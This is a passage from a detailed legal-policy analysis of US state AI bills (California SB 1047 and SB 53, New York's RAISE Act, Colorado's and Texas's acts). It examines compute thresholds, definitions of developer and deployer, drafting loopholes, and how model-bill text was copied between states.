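| SB 53, July 2025 | The attorney general, every year from 2027 | Could not add developers that were poorly funded or far behind the frontier |
| SB 53, as enacted | The legislature | Gets yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
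| RAISE Act, June 2025 | The legislature | No regular review |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The legislature, and possibly the new office | Unclear whether a rule could change a number in the statute |

An agency can update the threshold fastest, but then the regulator decides whom it regulates. Sharp and Tosney recognised this danger when they proposed such a power for SB 1047. Their proposal required the agency to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and put it under a five-member board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. It also sensibly kept the old threshold in force if the agency missed its deadline, so the law would always have one.

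In practice, though, the agency could raise the compute threshold but hardly lower it, because it had no power over the bill's $100 million cost test. Sharp and Tosney wanted the agency to be able to respond if a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous. At $2 a chip-hour, such a model costs about $14 million to train, so the bill would not have covered it even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25. The staff warned that the legislature might have to change the cost test if 10^26 operations became cheaper, but they did not mention that the test already excluded the 10^25 models they had in mind.

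The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, with more careful instructions. The attorney general had to consider whether companies could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify this. If he found that small developers posed a catastrophic risk, he could only report it to the legislature. Opponents disliked even this limited power, and in September legislators replaced it with an advisory provision.

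California's Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It may suggest measures other than compute and revenue, such as a model's abilities. This keeps the decision with elected members and gives companies, which plan training runs months ahead, more warning of changes. However, the legislature doesn't have to respond to the recommendations.

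It is less clear whether New York's new office could lower the threshold on its own. Morrison Foerster describes the office's rulemaking power as broad, but courts don't usually let an agency change a number that the legislature put in a statute, so the office would be taking a risk if it tried.

California's first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators act on it that year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's order.

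## Who counts as a developer?

A compute threshold can identify which models a law covers, but not who must comply. Most AI products have several makers, so the drafters in each state had to decide which people and companies to hold responsible.

| Text | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, with five exclusions | No such term |
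| SB 1047, 18 June 2024 | "performs the initial training of a covered model", or fine-tunes one heavily enough | No such term |
| Colorado, 2024 | "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system | "deploys", meaning uses, a high-risk system |
| Colorado, 2026 | Makes or sells a covered tool, makes a component meant for one, or modifies a tool "such that it becomes" covered, with several exclusions | "deploys" a covered tool |
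| Texas HB 1709 | "develops" a high-risk system, or "substantially or intentionally modifies" any AI system | "deploys" a high-risk system, meaning to "put into effect or commercialize" it |
| Texas HB 149 | "develops" a system "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided" in Texas | "deploys" a system for use in Texas |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | No such term |
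| RAISE Act, as amended | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | No such term |

The California and New York bills regulate companies that train very large models, so they don't need a term for a business that only uses one. Legislators in Colorado and Texas started with tools that affect people's jobs and loans, so their bills had to divide duties between the companies that make these tools and the businesses that use them.

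Colorado's 2026 act keeps the old definition of "deployer", as the law blog Byte Back writes, except that it renames the product. But the legislature dropped the separate definition of "deploy", which had been "to use". Texas's HB 149 also defined "deploy" when it was filed, but the enacted law does not, so a company that only sells a system can't be sure whether it has deployed one.

### Two loopholes in SB 1047

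Until 18 June 2024, SB 1047 defined a developer as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. The last phrase is nearly circular, since the definition was meant to settle who has responsibility.

The bill then excluded five categories: third-party machine-learning platforms, AI infrastructure platforms, "a computing cluster", application developers who use other people's models, and end-users. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether OpenAI would no longer count as a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model.

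A cluster is a set of machines, not a "person" under the bill, so the exclusion did nothing if read literally. Its author must have meant the company behind the machines, probably a cloud company that rents them to others. But the text did not distinguish that company from a laboratory that owned its machines. The word "third-party" would have done so, but it appeared only before the machine-learning platforms. A judge might well have refused to exempt a laboratory on this ground. Still, several of the largest AI companies own data centres and could have used the wording to argue that they were exempt.

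The committee closed the loophole by redefining a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing model above the limit described in the last section. This made the list of exclusions unnecessary, because a cloud company or app maker that doesn't train models doesn't meet the definition.

The fix also removed the word "owns", so a company that bought a model outright from the laboratory that trained it was arguably not a developer, because it had done no training itself. New York's sponsors addressed this in the RAISE Act as passed, under which a company that acquired all the rights to a frontier model also took on the seller's duties.

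The other loophole was an exemption for copies. The 5 June text exempted a "derivative model" from most of the bill's requirements and counted "a modified or unmodified copy" as a derivative. It did not require the copy to belong to somebody else. Sharp and Tosney explained that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged onto different hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt. Companies normally run a model by copying its weights onto many machines, so the exemption could have covered ordinary commercial use.

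The loophole was probably narrower than the staff thought. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they quoted a provision that put the pre-release duties on "a developer of the nonderivative version of the covered model". A laboratory that copied its own model was still the developer of the original, so a court could have held it to those duties when it released the copy. Even so, the drafting was poor, because limiting the loophole depended on a court reading the exemption together with that provision.

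The committee's new text refers throughout to "covered models and covered model derivatives" and makes the developer responsible for both, so a developer can no longer avoid responsibility by calling a model a derivative. A derivative now includes an unmodified copy, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a lightly fine-tuned copy, and a copy combined with other software.

### Four companies and one hiring tool

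Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model large enough to meet every size threshold. A start-up with 15 employees fine-tunes it on job adverts and personnel records, using little computing power. A large software firm uses the fine-tuned model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool. A supermarket chain buys it and adjusts the settings so that employment gaps count more heavily against an applicant. Each of the four does business in all four states.

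| Text | Laboratory | Start-up | Software firm | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Developer, unless the cluster exclusion applies | Unclear | Escapes | Escapes |
| SB 1047, 18 June 2024 | Developer | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Colorado, 2024 | Developer, but its duties are unclear | Probably a developer | Developer | Deployer, possibly also a developer |
| Colorado, 2026 | Probably escapes | Developer, if it markets the model for hiring | Developer | Deployer |
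| Texas HB 1709 | Developer, but its duties are unclear | Escapes as a small business | Developer and deployer | Deployer and developer |
| Texas HB 149 | Developer | Unclear | Developer | Deployer |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Large developer | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developer | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the two measures aimed at catastrophes, define "developer" most clearly, at least after a California committee amended SB 1047. They also exclude the most people. That is a policy choice, since a tool that ranks shop managers does not pose the kind of risk they target, such as a hundred deaths.

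The 5 June text of SB 1047 did not make clear whether the start-up was a developer. The start-up seemed to be one because it had created a modified model. But it was also building on someone else's model, and the bill excluded "an application developer using sourced models" without defining that term.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, the laboratory is clearly a developer, because it develops an AI system. But most of the duties fall on developers of high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does "when deployed", and it is unclear whether this covers only the finished ranking tool or also the language model inside it. The laboratory has some protection either way, because its duty of care extends only to "intended and contracted uses", so if it never intended the model for hiring, it could say so in its defense.

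Colorado's 2026 act answers this question better. A company that makes a component is a developer only if it designs, advertises or contracts for the component to be part of a covered tool. The start-up meets this condition if it sells its model as a way to screen applicants, while the laboratory meets it only if its sales staff sign a contract to supply a hiring product. The act also excludes a component maker that did not actually know about the covered use.

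But one of the exclusions in the Colorado General Assembly's new text could leave a tool with no developer at all. A company stops being a developer if an unaffiliated person modifies its tool in a way that changes the tool's "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted use". The software firm could argue that the supermarket changed the "configured" use by adjusting the settings. The supermarket would not become the developer instead, because it didn't turn an ordinary tool into a covered one, and the act excludes companies that develop and use a tool only for internal purposes. Nobody would then have to give the supermarket the technical documentation it needs to explain its decisions to applicants.

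A court would probably say that the tool's use has not changed, because it still ranks applicants as the firm intended. That seems right for settings the firm supplied. The reasoning works less well if the supermarket starts using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss. The firm would then not be responsible, as the legislature presumably wanted, and the supermarket would have to explain the dismissals without a developer to ask.

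HB 1709 defined "deploy" to include "commercialize", so the software firm that sold a hiring tool was both a developer and a deployer. The bill excused a developer that was also a deployer from the yearly impact assessment, unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. The firm and the supermarket might therefore both have had to assess the same tool.

Under HB 1709, the supermarket could become a developer without changing the software, because the bill treated a deployer as a developer if it put its "name or trademark" on a high-risk system already on the market. Displaying the supermarket's logo on the page where applicants used the tool would arguably have been enough. The rule makes sense for a company that sells someone else's product as its own, but the wording did not require a sale.

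Texas's HB 149 does not define "develop", so the start-up can't tell whether fine-tuning counts. This matters much less than it would have under HB 1709, because the bans in the final text mostly apply to any "person" who develops or deploys a system with a forbidden intent. However, the ban on discrimination exempts an "insurance entity", which includes the developer of a system that an insurer uses, if that developer is subject to the laws on unfair insurance practices. A start-up that fine-tunes models for insurers might therefore benefit from counting as a developer.

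### When does a change make a new developer?

Colorado's 2024 act counted a company as a developer if it "intentionally and substantially modifies" a system, which the act defined as making a deliberate change that results in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Suppose a supermarket deliberately changes the settings of its hiring tool to penalise gaps in employment, which is likely to hurt mothers who took time off. If the tool already penalised gaps a little, the supermarket has only made an existing risk larger, and the act doesn't make clear whether a larger risk counts as a new one. The definition in Texas's HB 1709 covered a change that "reasonably increases the risk", so it would have included the supermarket either way.

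Becoming a developer in Colorado would have placed fairly little extra burden on the supermarket. Under the 2024 act, a developer that was also the system's deployer didn't have to prepare a developer's documentation unless it provided the system to an unaffiliated company.

Systems that keep learning after they are sold caused more difficulty. If the ranking tool learns from the managers' choices, it changes every week without anyone editing it. The 2024 act excluded such changes from its definition of a modification only if four conditions all held. One was that the *deployer*, or its contractor, had determined the change in advance when it completed its first impact assessment, so the software firm's protection depended on its customer's assessment.

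The 2026 act replaces the risk test with one about use. A change counts if it materially alters what the tool is for, as shown by its documents, advertising, configuration or contracts. A company can check these sources more easily than it can predict discrimination. The new test misses a change that makes a hiring tool much more biased without changing its purpose, but the 2026 act no longer includes a duty to prevent bias that such a change could trigger.

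Texas's HB 1709 would have required a new impact assessment within 90 days of any modification that increased a model's risk of discrimination. A critic quoted by Fortune complained that frontier language models undergo such modifications "almost monthly". This is an overstatement, because an update that only improved a model's arithmetic, for example, would not have counted. However, a supermarket that rents access to a model can't easily tell what an update changed, and a cautious one might have repeated the assessment every time. The bill exempted small businesses, so the start-up would have been exempt, although Fortune reported that the bill covered developers of any size.

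### Open weights, affiliates and universities

A laboratory that publishes its model's weights may never learn that a start-up has fine-tuned them. SB 1047 still left the laboratory responsible for lightly fine-tuned copies. The June amendments required developers to have reasonable safeguards against critical harm from a model's derivatives, but the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

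Texas's HB 1709 exempted the developers of open-source systems, but few could have used the exemption. A system was open source only if its developer published enough about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Many companies publish weights without disclosing that much about their data. The conditions also conflicted. Anyone had to be free to use the system "for any purpose", yet the developer had to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use it as a high-risk system without substantial modifications. A general language model will rank job applicants without any modification if someone asks it to. A developer that prevented this would no longer be offering the system for any purpose.

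HB 149 has no such exemption. Its definition of a developer includes someone whose system is "given" away in Texas, which covers model weights released for free. But a developer is not liable merely because another person uses its system in a way the act forbids.

A company might also split itself up, for example by putting its training in a subsidiary with no assets, so that the state could recover little by suing. SB 1047's June text required courts to disregard the corporate structure if the affiliates had set it up to limit liability "purposely and unreasonably", or if it would frustrate the recovery of penalties. New York's amended law instead adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's in its size test.

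Colorado's 2026 act is more lenient toward affiliates. Its exclusion for internal use covers "use and development activities by affiliates", so if the supermarket's technology subsidiary builds the ranking tool for the group's shops, the group has deployers but no developer. This is reasonable, since the documentation would stay within the group and the shops still owe applicants a notice and an explanation.

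Each state also treats universities differently:

- **California:** SB 1047 applied to a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, which is private, was plainly a person. The University of California is a state institution and could have argued that it was not one, even though the bill's staff hoped to place a public computing cluster there.
- **New York:** the RAISE Act as passed exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.
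- **Colorado:** the 2026 act excludes a tool built solely for research, if nobody uses it to make a consequential decision in that research. A university that tests an admissions tool on old applications is not a developer. If it tries the tool on this year's applicants, the research exclusion fails, but the one for internal use probably still applies. The university would be a deployer.
- **Texas:** HB 149's ban on social scoring leaves out public universities, but its bans on any "person" probably bind them, since Texas's general rules for reading statutes count government bodies as persons.

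### Drawing the definitions as a graph

These definitions depend on other definitions, and a reader can quickly lose track of them. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a team from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, proposes drawing them as a diagram. Each defined term is a point, or "node", and an arrow runs from one term to another if the first term's definition uses the second. If "deployer" means someone who deploys a "high-risk system", an arrow runs from "deployer" to "high-risk system".

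A computer can then count the arrows. The American Privacy Rights Act, a federal bill from 2024, defines 60 terms. The word "individual" appears in 36 other definitions, so a mistake in its definition would affect much of the bill. The definition of "sensitive covered data" uses 18 other defined terms, more than any other definition, and a mistake in any of them could make it wrong too.

A computer can also look for cycles, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. Pham and colleagues give an example from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks. It defines a "consumer report" as certain information communicated by a "consumer reporting agency", and a "consumer reporting agency" as a business that gathers information in order to supply "consumer reports". A data broker that sells files on people's finances could say without contradicting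 itself that it is an agency and its files are reports, or that neither is true. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that parts of the law do not apply to them, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has acknowledged the circularity.

The same method works on HB 1709. This graph shows six of its terms:

```
distributor ---> developer ---> high-risk system ---> consequential decision
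                  :     ^
                  :     |
                  :     +--------------------+
                  v                          |
       substantial modification ---> algorithmic discrimination
```

The dotted arrow marks a broken reference in HB 1709. The bill defined an "intentional *and* substantial modification", or "substantial modification" for short, but its definition of "developer" instead covered anyone who "substantially *or* intentionally modifies" an AI system. Read literally, this included anyone who made a deliberate change, however trivial, such as a supermarket that changed the colour of the score display.

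The error also affects definitions that depend on "developer". A distributor was someone "other than the Developer" who put a system on the market. A reseller that translated the tool's menus into Spanish had intentionally modified it, so it arguably stopped being a distributor and took on a developer's duties, including a written report on the training data. The definition of "algorithmic discrimination" exempted self-testing by developers and deployers but not by distributors, so becoming a developer would also have given the reseller that exemption.

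The "or" was very probably a drafting error. Another section of HB 1709 treated a deployer as a developer if it "intentionally *and* substantially" modified a high-risk system, and that rule would have been pointless if any intentional change already had the same effect. No sponsor or committee is known to have confirmed that the "or" was an error, and Capriglione soon replaced the bill with HB 149.

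The graph also contains a harmless cycle. It runs from "developer" through "substantial modification" to "algorithmic discrimination" and back, but the last arrow exists only because of the exemption for self-testing. Someone deciding whether the supermarket is a developer would hardly ever need to follow it. SB 1047's June text had a similar loop. It defined a developer as a person that trained a covered model, but whether a model was covered depended on its cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". In practice, the company training the model knows that it is doing so and can work out the cost.

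Pham and colleagues also argue that some cycles are more problematic than others. In another federal bill, they found a cycle that drafters could break by deleting five words, "with respect to personal data", from the definition of "process". The cycle in Colorado's 2026 act between "materially influence" and "consequential decision" deserves more attention, because companies have to apply both terms to find out whether the law covers them.

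A search for circular references would also have missed the worst faults in these definitions. The "or" in HB 1709 breaks a reference instead of creating a loop, and a program that matched only the exact defined terms would not have drawn the dotted arrow. California's "computing cluster" exclusion was an ordinary reference to a defined term, and the committee's staff found the loophole by imagining a company that owned its machines.

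## How much of the text was copied, and did copying spread errors?

The Colorado and Texas bills both regulate "high-risk" systems, define a "consequential decision" and include a test for whether software was a "substantial factor" in one. Two drafters working separately are unlikely to have chosen the same three terms. State legislators often borrow text from each other, companies and advocacy groups. This saves time but can carry a mistake from one state to the next.

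Pham and colleagues, who drew definitions as graphs, also tried to measure this borrowing. They compared 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced in Congress and the state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. Workday, which sells human-resources software, reportedly wrote the first. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released the second in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies, finished the third in August 2024.

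A program split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. It then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

| Template | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
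| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 25 matches, about 1.4% of the bills. None came from Colorado. The team suggests that bad publicity and organised opposition in 2024 may partly explain the fall in Workday's count.

### What the matching rule misses

Legislators did not necessarily write the other 98.6% themselves, because the test covered only three templates and many others are available. CWA's *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), a union template, appeared after the study and lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to watch for. More importantly, states can copy each other's bills, and the template counts don't include that copying.

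The rule also cannot detect reworded ideas. Carvão and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the meaning of documents instead of their wording. But two bills can have the same aims even if neither author has read the other's bill, so similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than similar wording.

The team also cut 245 bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around terms such as "artificial intelligence", which left an average of 23% of the text. It therefore would not have counted copied sentences elsewhere in those bills.

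Connecticut's SB 2, a broad AI bill that Senator James Maroney introduced in February 2024, shows how much the threshold matters. Maroney has said he considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its template, and a journalist found key passages that matched it almost word for word. Yet the bill fell below the study's threshold, perhaps because it borrowed fewer than ten sentences. The team also looked only at the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still rewriting his that March, so that version may have lacked some of the borrowed text.

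A high score can also hide a major change in meaning. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in a 200-character sentence takes at most 11 deletions and 11 insertions, out of 400 characters in the two sentences together, so the score stays above 94%. A program would classify the sentences as near-copies, even though the change can determine whether a law covers most hiring software or very little of it.

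### Workday's "controlling factor"

In early 2024 a reporter obtained Workday's draft bill, which was marked confidential. More than half of the Fortune 500 use the company's products. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared the draft with bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. All six closely resembled central parts of the draft. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is true, its wording may have reached those states through other people.

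Pham and colleagues later confirmed most of this. They found the same bills apart from Connecticut's, and added one from Oklahoma.

The disputed passage limited each bill to tools that a company had "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Suppose a supermarket buys software that ranks job applicants. The software company markets the rankings as advice only, and a manager approves whoever ranks first without reading the applications. On paper the manager controls the decision, so both companies can say that the law doesn't apply to them.

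The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, made this argument to a Connecticut committee on 29 February. It said that software companies "almost invariably" describe their tools as assistance for humans, and that they could trivially exempt themselves with a disclaimer. It also described a "catch-22" in which a company that considered itself exempt would not have to tell anyone that it used the tool, so the people affected would never learn that there was an exemption claim to challenge. The group's Matt Scherer told The Record that the phrase was a loophole "that swallows the entire law".

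Other critics objected because the template required companies to assess their own tools but did not require independent audits, and because it gave workers no right to sue.

Workday replied that a law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed, accountable person uses its output but stays in control. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance.

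Workday's distinction is reasonable, since a manager who glances at a ranking and then reads every application is making the decision herself. But the text let companies decide for themselves which side of that distinction they were on. It also left the key term vague. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024), neither California's AB 2930, as introduced in February 2024, nor Virginia's HB 747 defined "controlling factor", a phrase both bills used. A tool that counts for 40% of a decision, more than any other factor, might or might not qualify.

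Leaving the phrase undefined was a drafting error if legislators expected companies to apply it consistently, but how much human involvement should exempt a tool is a policy question. California and Connecticut both switched to "substantial factor" within months. The change both clarified and widened the bills, so it doesn't prove that the original wording was a mistake.

It is also unclear who wrote the phrase first. *AB 331*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2023 bill, already contains it, along with the words about developing and marketing. Pham and colleagues don't know when Workday began sharing its template, and they warn that the 2023 bills may have influenced the template rather than the reverse. Nineteen trade associations opposed AB 331, so not all of industry wanted the bill.

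Even California's list of bill sponsors did not reveal Workday's role in AB 2930. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) describes the bill as "author-sponsored", meaning no outside group formally proposed it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release introducing the bill quoted a Workday lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

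Another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, told Washington legislators that companies had so much to offer them because most lawmakers "are not running for office thinking about AI as often as we ...".

### The working group

Maroney also chaired the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the think tank that organised its meetings. The committee included Rodriguez, who carried Colorado's act; Capriglione, who carried the Texas bills; and Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were only for lawmakers and their staff. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024.

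The members wanted their states' laws to fit together. In an open letter published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they said they had worked together since 2022 and planned to release draft model legislation by the start of January 2025. They added that a model written by some members did not mean the others endorsed it. Rodriguez, Capriglione and Bauer-Kahan signed the letter, as did Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

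When Texas took up HB 1709, opponents of state AI laws attacked the group and accused the Future of Privacy Forum, which supported it, of importing European regulation. The forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this on 25 February 2025 and announced that the forum would stop supporting the group. He described the forum as a neutral facilitator that got over 90% of its money from the private sector. "We did not play any role in the Texas AI bill," he wrote, adding that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

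By April the group was "on pause", Maroney told Privacy Daily (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*). He said the forum had given only administrative support and that a new organisation would take over. Ted Cruz, who chaired the U.S. Senate's commerce committee, was meanwhile investigating whether the forum had used federal grants to promote state AI laws. Polonetsky had said no grant money went to the group.

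The forum's denial may well be true, although it had an obvious reason to distance itself from an unpopular bill. Capriglione didn't need anyone to give him Colorado's wording, because the act was public and its sponsor sat on the same committee.

### From Connecticut to Colorado and Texas

The bills' texts are better evidence of copying than the participants' accounts. Connecticut's SB 2 was introduced two months before Colorado's bill, and the two have much in common.

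| | Connecticut SB 2, April 2024 substitute | Colorado, 2024 | Texas HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | Same | Reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination |
| What counts as discrimination | A higher risk of "unjustified" treatment or impact | A higher risk of "unlawful" treatment or impact; as enacted, the treatment or impact itself | Unlawful discrimination |
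| The tool's role in the decision | "Controlling factor", changed that month to "substantial factor" | "Substantial factor": can alter the outcome | "Substantial factor": likely to alter the outcome, and outweighs every other factor |
| Modification that makes someone a developer | Creates "any new risk" of discrimination | Creates "any new reasonably foreseeable risk" | "Reasonably increases the risk" |

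The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination in almost the same words as the amendment Rodriguez offered on the Colorado Senate floor. Both list age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information and limited proficiency in English, in that order. Connecticut's bill and Colorado's act also have nearly identical rules on telling people about a high-risk system. Both require deployers to state the system's purpose, the nature of the decision and their own contact details, and to describe the system in plain language. Colorado's act also requires deployers to give the notice before the decision.

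Connecticut's text contains the exemption that xAI later attacked in its lawsuit against Colorado. The exemption lets companies use AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historic discrimination". Colorado's act has "historical" instead of "historic".

The two bills changed at about the same time, in late April 2024. The version that Connecticut's Senate passed, as summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), defined a substantial factor as one that helps in making a consequential decision and is "capable of altering the outcome". The Colorado Senate's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) defines the term in the same words. The dates are too close to show which state copied the other, or whether both took the definition from a shared draft.

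Some of the wording later went back from Colorado to Connecticut. In April 2024, Connecticut's definition of a developer had three parts, covering general-purpose models, generative systems and high-risk systems. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2025) instead covers anyone who "develops, or intentionally and substantially modifies, an artificial intelligence system", which matches Colorado's definition except for two added commas.

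HB 1709 belongs to the same family of bills, but Capriglione changed more. He kept the term "substantial factor" but gave it a meaning much closer to Workday's "controlling factor", since the tool had to outweigh everything else. A company that assumed the term meant the same as in Colorado's act would have been wrong. Like Connecticut's bill, HB 1709 also required a new impact assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification. Capriglione may have taken that rule directly from Connecticut's text or found it elsewhere.

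HB 149, the law Texas finally passed, dropped nearly all of this but kept a presumption that a defendant used reasonable care. Connecticut's bill has a corresponding presumption, which makes sense there because the same subsection begins with a duty of reasonable care.

### From California to New York

SB 1047 was more original. Apart from its compute threshold, much of it had no obvious precedent, which may help explain why it needed so many corrections.

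The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same compute and cost thresholds as SB 1047, gave developers the same time to report a safety incident, and also aimed to prevent "critical harm". The maximum fines were the same for a model that cost $100 million to train. But Bores did not repeat SB 1047's early mistakes about testing. Californians had debated those mistakes in public, so a later drafter could learn from them.

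Governor Hochul then had most of that text replaced with SB 53's. The known errors in New York's final law are mostly in the parts New York added, such as the fine for failing to register, or where those parts meet the borrowed ones, such as the confidentiality clause that cites the wrong section. Indiana's 2015 religious freedom law had a more serious problem of this kind. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) describes how legislators combined a provision like one in South Carolina's law with another like one in Texas's. Together they gave businesses room to discriminate against gay customers, and the legislature quickly had to amend the law.

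### Do short-staffed legislatures copy more?

Colorado's legislature has far fewer staff than California's or New York's, so it seems the most likely of the three to borrow text for its bills. Political scientists have tested whether legislatures with fewer staff borrow more, but on subjects other than AI.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied ALEC, whose model bills often come from its member companies' lawyers. He combined an internal ALEC list of 231 model bills that states had enacted in 1995 with a survey of legislators from that year. The median state had enacted three. Compared with an average state, a state enacted nearly three more if its legislators spent one standard deviation less time on policy, and nearly two fewer if its legislature was one standard deviation more professional.

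The pattern also held for individual legislators. Among 1,236 legislators in ten states, those with no committee leadership posts were predicted to take about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% compared with 10%, and there was no clear gap among the most liberal.

In his state figures, California and New York were among the five states where legislators introduced the most bills copied from ALEC that year, but both were near the bottom for enacting them. Colorado and Texas were in the upper half.

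Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that ALEC compiled the list itself and might have exaggerated, though he checked ten states and matched nearly all the bills to real legislation. He also acknowledges that he had data for only one year, had no comparable group on the left, and couldn't show that a shortage of time and staff caused the copying. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, a later paper by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, estimates that legislators derived 1,573 enacted bills from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals between 1995 and 2013.

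Hansen and colleagues studied copying between states using nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread across the country between 1982 and 2014. They compared each new law with the most similar earlier one and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 100, based on how often each word appears. Indiana's law on abandoned newborns, for example, scored 71 against Texas's because it reused much of the language but changed the age limit and protected the parent's identity.

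They estimated that a law would score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. Scores were about nine points higher where an interest group had circulated a template. Spending on staff seemed to matter more than pay or session length, but this result did not hold up in a second statistical model, and they call it suggestive.

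The 12 policies were not a random sample, and a score based on word counts ignores word order. Two laws on the same subject will look somewhat alike even if nobody copied anything. The period also ends long before states began writing laws like these four.

Colorado fits the theory well. It had few staff and 28 days, and it used a great deal of Connecticut's language. New York doesn't fit, because it has one of the most professional legislatures in the country, yet its final law borrows more heavily than anything Texas enacted. Hochul wanted California's text because it was California's, and more staff would not have changed that. The research helps explain copying that saves work, but it is less useful for explaining copying that is part of a political bargain.

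### What copying gained, and which errors it spread

The strongest argument for copying is that companies can follow one set of rules. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative who worked with Workday and other companies on his bill, told The Record that he wanted to avoid conflicting legal regimes. New York's final law partly achieves this, since an AI laboratory can use much of the same safety plan in California and New York. Colorado's law did not, because the rules it was meant to share with many states had not been enacted anywhere else. Connecticut's bill had failed in 2024 after its governor threatened a veto.

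No company had tried to comply with Connecticut's text and no court had interpreted it, so copying it didn't provide tested wording, which is another supposed benefit of copying. New York at least copied a law that California had enacted after two years of argument about its predecessor.

Even wording that works in one state may work less well in another. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) described a study by Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell of state laws on bullying, teenage vaping and organ donation. They found that copied laws were about 12% less successful than customised ones. Jansa suspects that copying skips the negotiations in which people notice problems and come to support a law, though the study did not test this. He said that a copied policy was still better than none.

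Copying can spread plain mistakes. In 2014 Missouri's governor vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, and Hansen and colleagues traced the error to an ALEC template. No error that clear has turned up in the four AI bills, but two faults appear in both Connecticut's text and Colorado's.

One error appears in both Rodriguez's floor amendment in Colorado and Connecticut's April text. Each required companies to guard against the risk of something it had already defined as a risk. Colorado's legislators corrected their version before the final vote.

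The other is the unclear reference to a "new" risk in the definition of a modification. It lasted longer because Colorado enacted it and kept it until the repeal.

A third fault came from changing one word of a shared passage. Connecticut's list of protected traits included limited proficiency in English, and its test was whether treatment was "unjustified". The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the word was undefined and recommended relying on existing discrimination law. Colorado's version replaced it with "unlawful", which was clearer for race or sex. But Colorado also kept the whole list, which created the act's uncertainty about English proficiency.

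Connecticut's April text lacks some other faults in Colorado's act. It has no useless exemption for calculators and spreadsheets, and it does not make a software company's protection depend on whether its customer predicted a change in an impact assessment.

Texas made some of its errors by departing from the common wording. Connecticut defined a consumer as "any individual who is a resident of this state", much as Capriglione's first draft did. Connecticut's definition had no exclusion like the one in HB 1709 that may have left out job applicants.
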